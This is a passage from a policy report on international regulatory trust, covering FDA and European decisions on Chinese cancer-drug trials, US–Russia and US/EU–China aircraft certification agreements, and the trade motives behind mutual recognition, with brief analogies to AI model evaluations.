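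Some authorities still require local data even when there is no known reason to expect a difference. For biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, South Korea requires data from 400 local patients and India from 200, although companies can submit the data after approval. *Global Harmonization of Biosimilar Development* found no analysis that had detected a difference in those populations. Skerritt and colleagues suggest that such requirements persist because of caution and habit, and that some countries may also use them to attract clinical trials.

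Ticagrelor was a harder case because small studies could resolve only part of the question. They showed that Japanese volunteers had more of the drug in their blood than Caucasian volunteers and that it inhibited their platelets more strongly, but not whether this would mean fewer heart attacks or more bleeding. A trial in Japan alone would have to be roughly as large as PLATO to measure a benefit of the same size.

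## Do Western regulators accept drug trials run in China?

American and European regulators both accept drug trials run in China, but not automatically. The FDA has approved some cancer drugs largely on Chinese evidence and refused others. It asks whether the results apply to American patients, much as Japan asked whether ticagrelor's trial results applied to Japanese patients. Regulators also had to ask whether the Chinese data were genuine.

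### China's campaign against bad data

On 22 July 2015 China's medicines authority, the predecessor of the NMPA, told the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to check their own trial data. *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion*, a study of spending in Chinese trials, describes the rules for these checks. A company that found problems could withdraw its application. If it went ahead and inspectors found inauthentic data, the authority would accept no applications from that company for three years. A hospital that had committed fraud would lose its right to run trials.

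Companies withdrew most of the applications, and estimates of the total share withdrawn or rejected run to about 80%. Under the order, withdrawing carried no penalty, while failing an inspection could shut a company out for years, so even a company with honest but incomplete records had good reason to withdraw. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of fraud in Chinese trials, though people sometimes cite it as the fraud rate. It does suggest that few companies expected their data to pass an inspection.

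China changed its rules on trials at the same time. Bollyky (2026) told a congressional hearing that the country let foreign companies run multiregional trials there from 2015, and joined ICH in 2017, adopting its guidelines on good clinical practice. From 2018 China cut the wait for permission to start a trial from years to months, and later to weeks. ICH's members elected China to the management committee in June 2018, so it now helps run the organisation. China's notice applying ICH's latest guideline on good clinical practice took effect on 31 March 2026, according to *China Profile Updated* from NIAID ClinRegs, an American government database of trial rules.

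In July 2018 China also issued a rule on accepting foreign trial data, with priority for critical, rare and childhood diseases (Pink Sheet's *Cancer, Orphan, Pediatric Drug Developers Join China Foreign Data Acceptance Party*). The rule follows the reasoning of ICH's E5 guideline. Chinese reviewers can accept foreign data in full, accept part and ask for more research, or reject the data, depending on the data's quality and on whether ethnic differences could change the result.

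The reforms did not fix everything. *Quality problems of clinical trials in China*, a literature review, found 54 studies that reported problems in how Chinese trials were run, including how they recorded data and handled consent and side effects. Those studies can't show how common the problems are, or whether Chinese trials have more of them than American ones.

### Sintilimab

Sintilimab is a cancer drug that the Chinese company Innovent Biologics developed with the American company Eli Lilly. It blocks PD-1, a protein that can keep the immune system from attacking tumours. Several drugs that work this way, including Merck's Keytruda, were already on sale in the United States.

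The evidence came from ORIENT-11, a trial in China of 397 patients who had not yet been treated for advanced non-squamous lung cancer. The trial excluded patients whose tumours had changes in the EGFR or ALK genes (Singh 2022, *FDA Opening Remarks*). This removed one well-known difference between the countries, because EGFR mutations are much more common in East Asian lung cancers.

All the patients received chemotherapy, with either sintilimab or a placebo. The cancer typically took 8.9 months to progress with sintilimab and 5.0 months without it. The rates of severe side effects were similar, at 61.7% with sintilimab and 58.8% without it, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA's ODAC Cites Need for Additional Research for Sintilimab Combo*.

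On 10 February 2022 the FDA put the application to its committee of outside cancer experts. Normally the committee would have weighed the drug's benefits against its risks. *FDA officials, advisors cast doubt on foreign-only clinical strategy* (Mezher, 2022) reported that the FDA instead made data from a single foreign country the central issue. Morrison Foerster's *FDA's Loud and Clear Message* records the one question the committee voted on, which was whether the companies should have to run more trials before the FDA decided, to show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice. Fourteen members voted yes and one voted no.

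The minutes, FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), show that members found the evidence of efficacy and safety convincing, but most thought that a trial from one region could not be generalised to the United States. Healio's *FDA committee calls for more research into lung cancer therapy* (2022) lists the three main reasons members gave for wanting another trial: all the patients came from one country, the comparison treatment was not standard American care, and the companies had not made survival the main measure of success.

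The objection to the comparison treatment would have applied equally to a trial run in Texas. American doctors were already giving Keytruda with chemotherapy, because a trial published in 2018 had shown that the combination helped patients live longer. ORIENT-11 could show that sintilimab was better than a placebo, but American patients needed to know whether it was as good as Keytruda. The choice of comparison also raises a question about consent, because patients who might receive only chemotherapy needed to know that researchers had found something better.

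The objection about survival is also scientific. A drug can delay the growth of a tumour without making patients live longer.

The scientific case for the single-country objection is weaker. The companies had the burden of showing that sintilimab did not work differently in Americans. The FDA had told them to demonstrate that the patients represented Americans in disease, sex, race, age and standard of care, and to address the ethnic factors in E5. This was a reasonable request, but E5 would often allow a company to meet it with a small bridging study. Such a study was unlikely to satisfy the FDA in this case because it could not fix the choice of comparison treatment.

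Policy played a part too. The Cancer Letter's *In a 14:1 vote, ODAC nixes a PD-1 drug developed in China* (2022) reported that the companies had designed ORIENT-11 to win approval in China, without consulting the FDA on the initial plan, and that the agency had 25 similar drugs in mind. BioCentury's *Interpreting FDA decisions on China-only data packages* (2022) reported that the FDA had encouraged such applications three years earlier to bring in cheaper competitors. So the companies had some reason to think the agency had changed its position after they had done the work.

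In March 2022 the FDA refused the application. It recommended a multiregional trial to test whether sintilimab was not meaningfully worse than the standard treatment, according to AgencyIQ's *External groups seek to chart course for global oncology trials*. Such a trial would have answered all the main scientific objections, but it would have been large, slow and expensive for a drug whose main attraction was a lower price.

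### The drugs that got through

NRI Digital's *FDA Approval* lists three conditions under which American rules allow a drug to be approved on foreign data alone. The data must apply to American patients and medical practice, competent investigators must have run the trial, and the FDA must be able to validate the data, by inspection if necessary. Several drugs supported mainly by Chinese data have met these conditions.

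| Drug and disease | Main evidence | FDA decision |
|---|---|---|
| Zanubrutinib, mantle cell lymphoma | A Chinese trial with no comparison group, and a smaller international one | Approved in 2019 |
| Sintilimab, lung cancer | One trial in China | Refused in 2022 |
| Surufatinib, neuroendocrine tumours | Two trials in China and a small American study | Refused in 2022 |
| Toripalimab, nasopharyngeal cancer | Trials in China, one of which also had patients in Taiwan and Singapore | Approved in 2023 |
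| Fruquintinib, colorectal cancer | One trial in China and a larger one in the United States, Europe, Japan and Australia | Approved in 2023 |

Toripalimab blocks PD-1, as sintilimab does, but its case differed mainly because of the disease it treats. Nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, is common in southern China and rare in the United States, where the FDA had never approved a drug specifically for it. The trial that supported toripalimab's use as a first treatment compared toripalimab plus chemotherapy with the same chemotherapy alone, the treatment American patients would have received. An American trial would have taken years to find enough patients, who had few good options in the meantime. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA nixes approvals based only on foreign data* similarly reports that the FDA had accepted limited foreign data for serious diseases without effective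 treatments, but not for another version of a drug Americans already had.

Approval of toripalimab still had to wait for the FDA to inspect the Chinese factory. Pandemic travel restrictions prevented a visit in 2022, and the agency let its decision deadline pass.

The FDA refused surufatinib, from the Chinese company Hutchmed, and asked for a multiregional trial. Hutchmed already had one for another of its drugs, fruquintinib, and the Chinese trial served as supporting evidence. The FDA may later approve a drug it has refused, as it did in April 2025 with penpulimab, another PD-1 drug for nasopharyngeal cancer. Global Key Solutions' *FDA CRL* summarises the earlier refusal, in which the FDA found no meaningful advantage over available treatments and also faulted the factory. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) notes that, by the time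 of the approval, the agency had inspected three investigators in a supporting trial run only in China.

The FDA has raised the same objection to Western companies' trials. In May 2025 its advisers voted that the results of a lymphoma trial of Roche's drug Columvi did not apply to American patients, according to Fierce Pharma's *Akeso, Summit's ivonescimab delayed progression of certain lung cancers*.

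### Ivonescimab and the 93%

By 2026 Chinese companies had begun including Western patients in their trials, but the FDA still refused one of their most promising drugs, partly because of where the evidence came from. Ivonescimab, from the Chinese company Akeso and its American partner Summit, blocks both PD-1 and a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels. China approved it in May 2024 for lung cancers with an EGFR mutation that had stopped responding to targeted drugs. Summit applied to sell it in the United States for the same use, supported by a trial called HARMONi.

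About 60% of HARMONi's patients were Chinese, but 257 of the 275 recorded cases of cancer progression or death (93%) came from China. The Chinese patients enrolled between January and November 2022, while clinics in North America and the EU began enrolling only in May 2023, so most of the Western patients had not been in the trial for long when researchers measured how long the drug held back the cancer. Nexithon Technologies' *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (2026) takes these figures from the FDA's letter of refusal, dated 13 November 2026.

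The precision of a hazard ratio depends on the number of events rather than the number of patients. If a trial has two equal groups and *d* events, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly the measured ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where *k* = e^(1.96 × 2/√*d*). *k* is about 1.3 for the 257 events in China and about 2.5 for the other 18. HARMONi's overall hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.52. Even if the patients outside China had shown exactly the same ratio, their interval would have run from about 0.21 to 1.31. That range includes 1, which means no effect, so those patients alone could not have shown that the drug worked.

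Gardner's *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (2026) reported that Summit's announcement emphasised a different problem, the lack of a proven survival benefit. Patients on ivonescimab lived a median of 16.8 months, compared with 14 months for the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.057). After Summit followed its Western patients for longer, the hazard ratio for death was 0.76 both overall and among Western patients, according to ifeng's *FDA发出CRL，依沃西单抗美国上市受阻，康方生物海外权益兑现添变数* (2026). The confidence interval for Western patients, 0.52 to 1.10, still included the possibility of no benefit.

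The matching ratios are decent evidence that the drug works about as well in Western patients. The FDA treated them as exploratory because Summit had not planned the analysis in advance and had used different cut-off dates for different regions. It also judged that delaying progression from 4.4 to 6.8 months did not outweigh the added side effects. The application would probably have failed on survival and side effects even with an ideal mix of patients.

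Summit was probably not surprised, because the FDA had raised the issue of the enrolment plan in March 2023, before any North American or EU clinic had enrolled a patient. To seek approval for this use again, the companies need a new trial at several centres, according to Caixin's *解药｜拒批中国明星双抗在美上市* (2026).

Summit already had a better-designed trial, HARMONi-3, in a different group of lung cancer patients. On 30 November it announced results for 603 patients, about 60% of them from North America and Europe. Ivonescimab with chemotherapy kept the cancer from progressing for a median of 10.4 months, compared with 6.4 months for Keytruda with chemotherapy. Sintilimab had lacked this kind of comparison. The advantage held in both Asian and Western patients. Gardner (2026) notes in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* that a survival benefit remains in question. Summit has not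 committed to seeking approval on these results. If it applies and the FDA refuses, where the patients came from will be a much less convincing reason.

### Europe has accepted more

European regulators also check whether foreign results apply to their patients, and EU law requires foreign trials to follow equivalent ethical and clinical standards. But European regulators have been more willing than the FDA to approve a drug for a common cancer based only on a trial from China. In July 2024 the European Commission authorised sugemalimab for advanced lung cancer based on a trial run entirely in China that, like ORIENT-11, compared the drug with chemotherapy alone. Two months later it authorised toripalimab for oesophageal and nasopharyngeal cancer. The oesophageal trial was also run entirely in China, and the FDA had not approved the drug for that use.

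Sugemalimab had an important advantage over sintilimab because its trial showed that patients lived longer, about 25 months compared with 17 in the control group. The two decisions therefore don't prove that Europe would have approved sintilimab. But they show that a competent regulator can find a China-only trial sufficient even when other treatments exist, which makes the American preference for multiregional trials look more like a policy choice than a scientific necessity.

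European regulators still reject weak evidence. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, which studied European applications from 2021 to 2025, found recurring objections to indirect measures of benefit and to unplanned subgroup analyses. A European reviewer could have raised both objections to HARMONi.

### Inspectors, politics and money

China has become a major source of drugs for Western companies. Companies registered more than 2,900 trials of new drugs there in 2025. In the first eight and a half months of 2026, foreign companies signed licensing deals for Chinese drugs worth more than $120 billion, up 36% on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026). Upfront payments made up only a little over $10 billion of that, and much of the rest depends on events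 such as foreign approvals. An FDA refusal can therefore cost a Chinese company a lot of money even if its drug sells well at home.

American politicians have begun to treat this dependence as a danger. At the end of April 2026, a House committee approved report language against using trial data from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in applications to begin human trials, according to Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* (2026). The language does not bind the FDA, and BioCentury, in *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026), considered it unlikely to survive. In August, after three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China, two Republican congressmen asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had recently audited the trial site.

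The FDA replied on 2 September, promising more inspections. According to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*, four senior officials wrote that the agency "actively welcomes and relies on" good foreign data and that its policy was "not protectionism". They were particularly worried about early trials in places where political conditions make it hard to know whether patients consented freely. The agency has already put more trial inspectors in its China office, which opened in 2008.

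The denial of protectionism is only partly convincing, because the FDA is also trying to bring early trials back to the United States. It has proposed halving the application fee for drugs with at least one early trial in the country. Safety concerns can justify requiring that data be open to inspection wherever a trial takes place, but they can't justify a discount for using an American clinic, at least not directly.

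Other American measures affect Chinese companies without excluding their data. The BIOSECURE Act restricts federal business with certain foreign biotechnology companies, and the Pentagon has put WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese research contractor, on its list of companies linked to China's military. Goodwin reports that many American companies are reassessing their Chinese partners in response. Many are also asking whether China will retaliate, perhaps by restricting FDA inspections.

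Chinese law could stop an FDA inspector from copying patient records. China's rules on human genetic resources limit what foreign organisations can collect and take out of the country, and its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids handing data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without permission. In their September statement, FDA officials complained, without naming China, about sites that make access depend on agreements the agency cannot sign, such as endorsements of political principles unrelated to the inspection.

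A government that doubted a foreign AI evaluation could repeat it within days if it had access to the same model, whereas the FDA cannot rerun a cancer trial and has to rely on the records. But the developer would have to grant that access, and a rival government might forbid it.

By joining ICH, China committed its trials to rules that American reviewers already knew. It tightened its own inspections at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in its trials came from membership. Membership did not give China a right to have its drugs approved, and the FDA gave up very little in return. The FDA still decides which comparison treatments are relevant, whether to send inspectors and whether to approve the drug. The arrangement can work despite considerable mistrust because the FDA does not have to rely on the NMPA's judgment, but it does need China to keep letting the inspectors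 in.

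## Have rivals accepted each other's aircraft certificates?

The United States accepted Russian findings about aircraft on a very small scale in the 1990s, and it has had procedures for accepting Chinese findings since 2017. Accepting these findings means relying on the judgement of the other country's regulator, which the FDA does not have to do when it reviews a Chinese cancer trial.

### Two Russian aircraft

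In December 1990 the Soviet government asked the United States for an airworthiness agreement. Technical work began in 1991, but the Soviet Union broke up that year and the FAA had to find out who was now in charge of certification. Lopez, writing in the magazine Flight International in 1996, described the new Aviation Register as a small body that relied heavily on aircraft designers for money and technical help. This was awkward because the FAA wanted a regulator independent of the designers.

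The FAA examined the Russian system through "shadow certification", in which its staff watch a foreign authority certify an aircraft. Russia chose two designs with American engines: the Il-103, a small piston-engined aeroplane, and the Il-96T, a large freighter.

The Il-103 took five years to certify, compared with an average of three for a similar American aircraft. Lopez later reported that FAA staff studied the design and the Russian certification process, and watched some of the flight tests. They found that the manufacturer, Ilyushin, kept drawings for each aircraft instead of one baseline design. The Aviation Register needed about nine months to develop an American-style system for controlling design changes. Military technicians also did some of Ilyushin's quality checks, and the FAA had to confirm that this worked. The Aviation Register's chairman told the trade publication FlightGlobal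 that the FAA could have approved the aircraft in 1996 if the factory's quality control had been in order.

The two governments reached their agreement in September 1998. The working rules, FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Design Approval, Production Activities, Export Airworthiness Approval* (1998), followed in December. They speak of "a high degree of mutual confidence", but the two sides accepted very different things:

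| | Russia accepted from the US | The US accepted from Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | New and used aircraft in the standard categories | Small metal aeroplanes with up to nine passenger seats, and large aeroplanes that carry only cargo |
| Engines and propellers | New ones | None, and the aircraft above had to use FAA-certified ones |
| Noise and emissions | The FAA's findings | No findings |

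The passenger version of the Il-96 was left out, although it had the same engines as the freighter. The FAA was presumably willing to rely on Russian findings only where a mistake would endanger few people on board.

Even for the aircraft on the list, the FAA decided which requirements applied and wrote extra ones for unusual features. It visited any factory it was not familiar with, and it used tests its own staff had witnessed to judge noise and emissions. For other requirements, it used Russian evaluations and tests as far as was practical.

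The Il-103 received its American certificate in December 1998 and the Il-96T in June 1999, but very little trade followed. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Jumbo Jet Flies Into Uncertain Skies* reported that Ilyushin had built only one Il-96T and could not deliver it to the airline Aeroflot because an American government loan had lapsed. The money had still not arrived later that year, FlightGlobal reported. Edwin Laird, who published a magazine on cargo aircraft, told The Moscow Times that airlines trusted the American engines and electronics but worried about everything else, including what they would do if the aircraft broke down.

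Certification does not cover the supply of spare parts, so an FAA certificate could not resolve Laird's question. The certificate was still worth having, because few banks would finance the sale of an aircraft to a third country without one from the United States or Europe.

China had a similar experience with the Y-12, a 19-seat turboprop. The FAA certified it in March 1995, making it the first Chinese-designed aircraft cleared for sale in the United States, but more than a year later it had no American customer.

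Europe went further with Russia in 2012, when EASA certified the Superjet 100, a passenger jet with about 100 seats. Wu (2026) writes in *Beyond Western Validation*, a trade analysis, that slow delivery of spare parts then hurt the jet's exports. Cooperation with Russia has since ended.

### The FAA watches China certify a jet

In 2010, the FAA began a shadow review of the ARJ21, a regional jet with up to 90 seats made by the state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (Comac). The FAA says it uses such reviews to decide whether to enter into an agreement with the other country's aviation authority, and does not necessarily intend to approve the aircraft (FAA 2018).

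Its staff inspected 53 of more than 300 tests that the CAAC had carried out, according to Wang (2015), in *Jet closer to market-entry clearance*. They also looked at how well Chinese officials understood American standards. In the World Economic Forum's *The future of China’s first homegrown commercial jet* (2015), someone who worked on the jet similarly said that the review was mainly about the CAAC's ability and methods.

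Comac had hoped that the shadow review would open the way to an American certificate. Just before it started, a Comac official told FlightGlobal that the company could apply for one if the CAAC passed. Unnamed people quoted by Govindasamy and Miller (2015), in *China-made regional jet set for delivery, but no U.S. certification*, said that the review ended in early 2015 after tensions over technical and bureaucratic issues. People close to Comac believed that the FAA had delayed partly for political and economic reasons. A Chinese certification official and people close to the FAA said that the two authorities were still working to resolve their differences. The FAA said that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 through the shadow review, and that Comac planned a modified version to meet American standards.

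The accusation of political delay comes from unnamed sources on one side, and the Il-103 also took five years. China certified the ARJ21 on 30 December 2014, and Chinese airlines flew it without American approval, which it still lacked in March 2024 (Lim 2024, *China's homegrown 737 competitor has to wait a while*).

Governments could adapt shadow reviews to AI fairly easily. American evaluators could watch Chinese evaluators test a Chinese model, or the reverse, without either government having to promise to accept the result. But FAA staff could compare what they saw with American rules very similar to China's, and AI evaluators have no such rules.

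### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in October 2005, but procedures covering every type of product followed only in October 2017 (Lynch, 2017, *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation*). So although the ARJ21 got no American certificate, the review of the Chinese system eventually led to an agreement.

On paper, the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) treats the United States and China as equals. Either authority can ask the other to validate any type of product, including airliners, and each gives the other's findings the same validity as its own. They accept some repair designs and replacement parts without issuing a second approval. If a Chinese factory builds an American-designed aircraft, the CAAC alone certifies and oversees the factory.

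The procedures use the same three routes as the US–EU ones: acceptance, streamlined validation and technical validation. But they leave the importing authority with much more control:

| | US–EU | US–China |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies a project | The home authority, and the importing authority must work with its classification | The home authority, but the importing authority has to confirm it and can dispute it |
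| Time for an approval without technical review | 15 or 20 working days | 35 working days |
| Limit on technical review | 25% of a full certification, once a joint board confirms that both sides are ready | None |
| Who settles disputes | A joint board | The heads of the two certification departments |

The FAA also keeps a list of subjects on which it wants more confidence in the CAAC before relying on it, and does a technical review of any project that touches one of them. The first version, FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017), is dated 30 November 2017, about a month after the procedures were announced. For airliners, it included all the rules on flight performance and handling, all those on electrical wiring, and most of those on construction, engine installation and equipment. The exceptions included rules on seats, emergency exits and cabin fires. For helicopters,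 engines and propellers, the FAA would fully review the first Chinese application and then decide what still needed checking.

Under this list, the FAA would check most of a new Chinese airliner itself, although the agreement's stated aim is to avoid duplicate work. The FAA hadn't necessarily found Chinese work on all these subjects to be bad. It had watched only a sample of the CAAC's tests on one jet, and may not have seen enough to judge.

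### How the EU–China agreement differs

The EU and China signed their agreement in Brussels on 20 May 2019, according to the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (2020). EU governments gave final approval on 26 June 2020 through the Council's *Decisión (UE) 2020/1075 del Consejo* (2020).

The EU's agreement with China lists about as broad a range of subjects as the US–EU agreement. In the treaty text from the Council of the European Union, the subjects include aircraft and their parts, environmental testing, design and production companies, maintenance companies and personnel licensing. But listing a subject only allows the two sides to cooperate on it. They accept each other's certificates on the terms of an annex, and the agreement started with only one annex, on certifying products.

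The US–EU agreement has further annexes on maintenance, pilot licences and flight simulators. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 7 March 2011* (2011) mentions its separate joint boards for certification and maintenance. An American repair station can get European approval through this agreement, but signing the Chinese agreement changed nothing for repair stations in China.

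### Europe's review of the C919

The C919 is Comac's competitor to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. Comac first sought European approval in 2019, but the pandemic put the work on hold. The CAAC certified the aircraft in September 2022, and China Eastern began flying it in May 2023. Comac restarted its European application that November and asked EASA to finish by 2026.

EASA did not commit to that date. Its acting head, Luc Tytgat, said in March 2024 that the agency did not yet know the aircraft well enough to judge how hard a quick approval would be, Lim reported. His staff first had to study the C919 again because its design had changed since they last looked at it. Tytgat also said no European airline had asked EASA to hurry.

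EASA's certification process has four steps:

1. Its engineers learn about the design and decide which requirements apply.
2. EASA and the manufacturer agree on how to show that the aircraft meets them.
3. The manufacturer demonstrates compliance, and EASA examines the evidence.
4. EASA settles any open points and issues the certificate.

Test flights are part of the third step. EASA confirmed in January 2026 that it had flown the C919 in Shanghai, according to NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026). The article also links Europe's slow progress to late deliveries of Airbus aircraft in China.

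By then the aircraft was also building a service record. China Southern finished the first heavy maintenance check of its C919s at the end of May, after three weeks and 6,000 hours of labour. Chen (2026) reported in *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch* that the results should help convince European regulators that the aircraft is durable.

The European test flights of China's C919 were nearly over by July. According to Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet*, two unnamed sources said that the pilots had found "no major hardware risks". The pilots had deliberately stalled the aircraft and performed other manoeuvres to gather data for comparison with certification requirements. The same sources warned that finishing the flights did not mean a certificate was imminent. EASA has not confirmed their account, and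 even if it is accurate, the finding does not cover the aircraft's software or Comac's paperwork.

The European flights in Shanghai suggest that EASA is checking more of the C919 than it would of a new Boeing. Under the US–EU procedures, European pilots may not use their flights to repeat the FAA's compliance work, but in Shanghai they seem to have been collecting compliance data themselves.

The European review was still under way on 20 November 2026, when Wu called Western validation "a multi-year process". Comac will almost certainly miss its target, because less than a month of 2026 is left and the final step is still to come.

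### Countries that accept Chinese certificates

An airline outside Europe and the United States does not need either authority's approval to fly a Chinese aircraft. Its own country has to accept the design, and several countries in Southeast Asia have done so for the ARJ21, which Comac now calls the C909. Wu describes the position in November 2026:

| Country | Airline and aircraft | Official step |
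|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | TransNusa: five C909s, the first in service since April 2023 | Approved the airline's use of the jet after evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights |
| Laos | Lao Airlines: two, since April 2025 | Issued a certificate accepting the design |
| Vietnam | VietJet: two, since April 2025, leased with crews from Chengdu Airlines | None described |
| Cambodia | Air Cambodia: agreed in July 2026 to buy 20 | Signed a cooperation memorandum with China |
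| Brunei | None | Accepted the aircraft's airworthiness |
| Thailand | None | Signed a memorandum in November 2026 on accepting products that the CAAC has approved |

These countries do not always accept certificates automatically. Each national authority makes the final decision, and Indonesia asked for its own demonstrations. Vietnam took on less responsibility than Indonesia or Laos because the Chinese airline supplies the crews and maintenance and keeps operational control.

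The C919's first international services involve even less foreign acceptance. Air China flew the first scheduled one, from Beijing to Mongolia, in August 2026. *China’s C919 makes first international flight* (Euronews, 2026) reported it as the aircraft's first trip outside China. Because the aircraft belongs to a Chinese airline, Mongolia could let it land under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention without approving the design. C909s and C919s have flown commercially to 12 countries outside mainland China, but many of those were flights that likewise needed no local approval of the design. No foreign airline has yet put a C919 into service.

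### Is a second bloc forming?

China has found a way to export aircraft without Western approval. Its memoranda with Cambodia and Thailand should make later approvals easier, and the Cambodian one came with Comac's largest overseas deal so far. If more countries sign, a manufacturer with a Chinese certificate could reach a sizeable market without applying to the FAA or EASA.

The countries that accept China's certificates don't yet amount to a bloc, though. Foreign airlines fly only nine C909s. China deals with each country separately, and nothing suggests that Laos accepts an aircraft because Indonesia did. Recognition is almost entirely one-way, since these countries build few aircraft that China could accept in return. They also still accept Western certificates. TransNusa and VietJet, for example, both fly Airbus aircraft.

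Airlines have their own reasons to want Western approval. Chen (2026), in *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*, reports that Bryan Foong, who runs the airline business of Malaysia Airlines' parent company, preferred to wait for Western certification. Foong said that a C919 would need acceptance in Malaysia and in the other countries the airline flies to, many of which rely on the two Western agencies. He suggested that opportunities might come in 2035 or later. Comac's persistence with EASA suggests that it expects other customers to think the same way.

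An EASA certificate for the C919 would probably weaken the case for a separate bloc, because hesitant countries could rely on Europe's review. A refusal would test that case, because any countries that still registered the airliner would be choosing China's judgement over Europe's, which none of them has had to do with the C909.

Rivals have therefore reached working agreements, accepted some parts and repairs, and conducted technical reviews of one aircraft at a time. Political hostility did not prevent this, perhaps because the importing authority could check for itself before relying on the other's findings. Even the US and the EU do not automatically accept each other's new airliners, but they start by assuming that the home authority's work is sound and examine selected areas. The FAA has not made that assumption about the Russian or Chinese authorities' work on a passenger airliner.

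## Is mutual recognition driven by safety or by trade?

Most of the demand for mutual recognition comes from companies that want to sell more, such as Comac, which wants a European certificate for its aircraft. Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish this demand from the supply, which depends on whether regulators are able and willing to rely on each other. The 1998 agreement between the United States and Europe shows why both matter, because business leaders pushed hard for it but could not make every regulator carry it out.

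### What exporters gain

A company that sells in two markets often pays for two sets of tests and waits for two approvals. Cernat (2022), in *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?*, notes that regulations affecting trade have multiplied even as tariffs have fallen. If both countries export, each can waive the second test for the other's companies in return for the same treatment.

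The 1998 agreement between the US and the EU began with companies' concerns about trade. In the late 1980s the EU was removing barriers between its own members, and American companies feared being left outside. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) describes how chief executives from both sides formed the Trans-Atlantic Business Dialogue to press for a single test that everyone would accept. Estimates of the savings ran to more than $1.5 billion. Some American companies also hoped the agreement would force their own regulators to become faster and cheaper. Consumer groups were suspicious for much the same reason. *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA's)* (2001), from TACD, a transatlantic network of these groups, called mutual recognition a trade promotion device that industry had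 promoted heavily.

Market access also gives each country a reason to keep its side of the agreement. Suppose recognition saves each country's exporters $100 million a year, and one government could save $20 million a year by checking its exports less carefully. If the other country noticed and suspended recognition, the careless country would lose more than it saved. But the threat of suspension won't deter a government if nobody would notice the weaker checks or if its exporters don't need the agreement.

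Each new agreement can create demand for another. Once American companies can skip a European test, their Japanese competitors have a reason to ask their government to negotiate the same deal. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this a possible "contagion effect".

### How much extra trade?

Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha estimate that trade rises by about 7% when a regional trade agreement includes commitments on technical barriers, according to a review of trade research by Correia de Brito and colleagues. Those commitments include common standards as well as mutual recognition, so the 7% is not the effect of recognition alone. For testing and certification, mutual recognition increased trade more than adopting the same procedures did.

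Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, also found that agreements on standards increase trade between members, though not necessarily with other countries. Common standards tended to reduce exports from developing countries outside the group. Mutual recognition helped trade more evenly, unless the agreement had restrictive rules of origin, which limit the benefit to goods made in member countries.

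But a study of Europe's agreement with Australia found no effect on trade, perhaps because it measured trade only two or three years after the agreement began. Researchers also have to account for the possibility that countries sign these agreements because they already trade a lot.

The gains from this kind of agreement are probably modest because a second test is usually a small part of the cost of selling abroad. Technical barriers added an estimated 6.5% to the cost of European electrical and electronic goods in the United States. Correia de Brito and colleagues estimate that the extra American certification could account for only about 2 percentage points of that. Most of the cost comes from differences between the rules, which the agreement leaves in place.

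### What regulators gain

Regulators have their own reason to want recognition. Imports under the FDA's supervision rose from 500,000 shipments in 1970 to 3.7 million in 1996, but its staff did not grow to match. An FDA official told Shaffer in 2001 that if the agency did less testing in Europe, it could pay more attention to products such as surgical gloves from Malaysia. By this reasoning, recognition makes people safer because it lets regulators move inspectors from places that a competent authority already oversees to places without reliable oversight.

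The savings come only after a regulator has spent years assessing its counterpart. The FDA complained that it had not received enough money for this work under the 1998 agreement. One of its officials told Shaffer that the agency had refused to compromise its mission for "balance of trade purposes".

Governments insist that recognition be mutual mainly because their exporters want the same treatment abroad. A regulator that was only short of inspectors could accept good foreign work without asking for anything back, and some do. Hong Kong accepts telecoms tests from every laboratory that the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) countries have accredited. Japan decided that mutual agreements cost too much to set up and maintain, so for some products its government picks foreign testing bodies itself, although it had recognised only seven. The US–EU inspection agreement on medicines serves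 both motives, because it saves both authorities inspection visits and spares importers some batch tests.

### What happened to the other annexes of 1998

The 1998 agreement covered five kinds of product besides medicines. How they fared is a rough test of how far commercial interest can make an agreement work.

| Annex | Commercial interest | Regulators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Strong on both sides | Willing | In operation since December 2000 |
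| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Strong on both sides | Willing | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational craft | Weak among American boat makers | Willing | Began in June 2000, unused since 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Mostly European | The American agency resisted | Never began |
| Medical devices | Present on both sides | The FDA resisted | Defunct since 2003 |

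Telecoms had the best conditions for mutual recognition. Manufacturers on both sides wanted quick access to a global market, and they increasingly worked to international standards. In 1998 the US Federal Communications Commission began letting private laboratories certify new equipment, which it had previously done itself. It probably also helped that a faulty telephone is less dangerous than a faulty heart valve.

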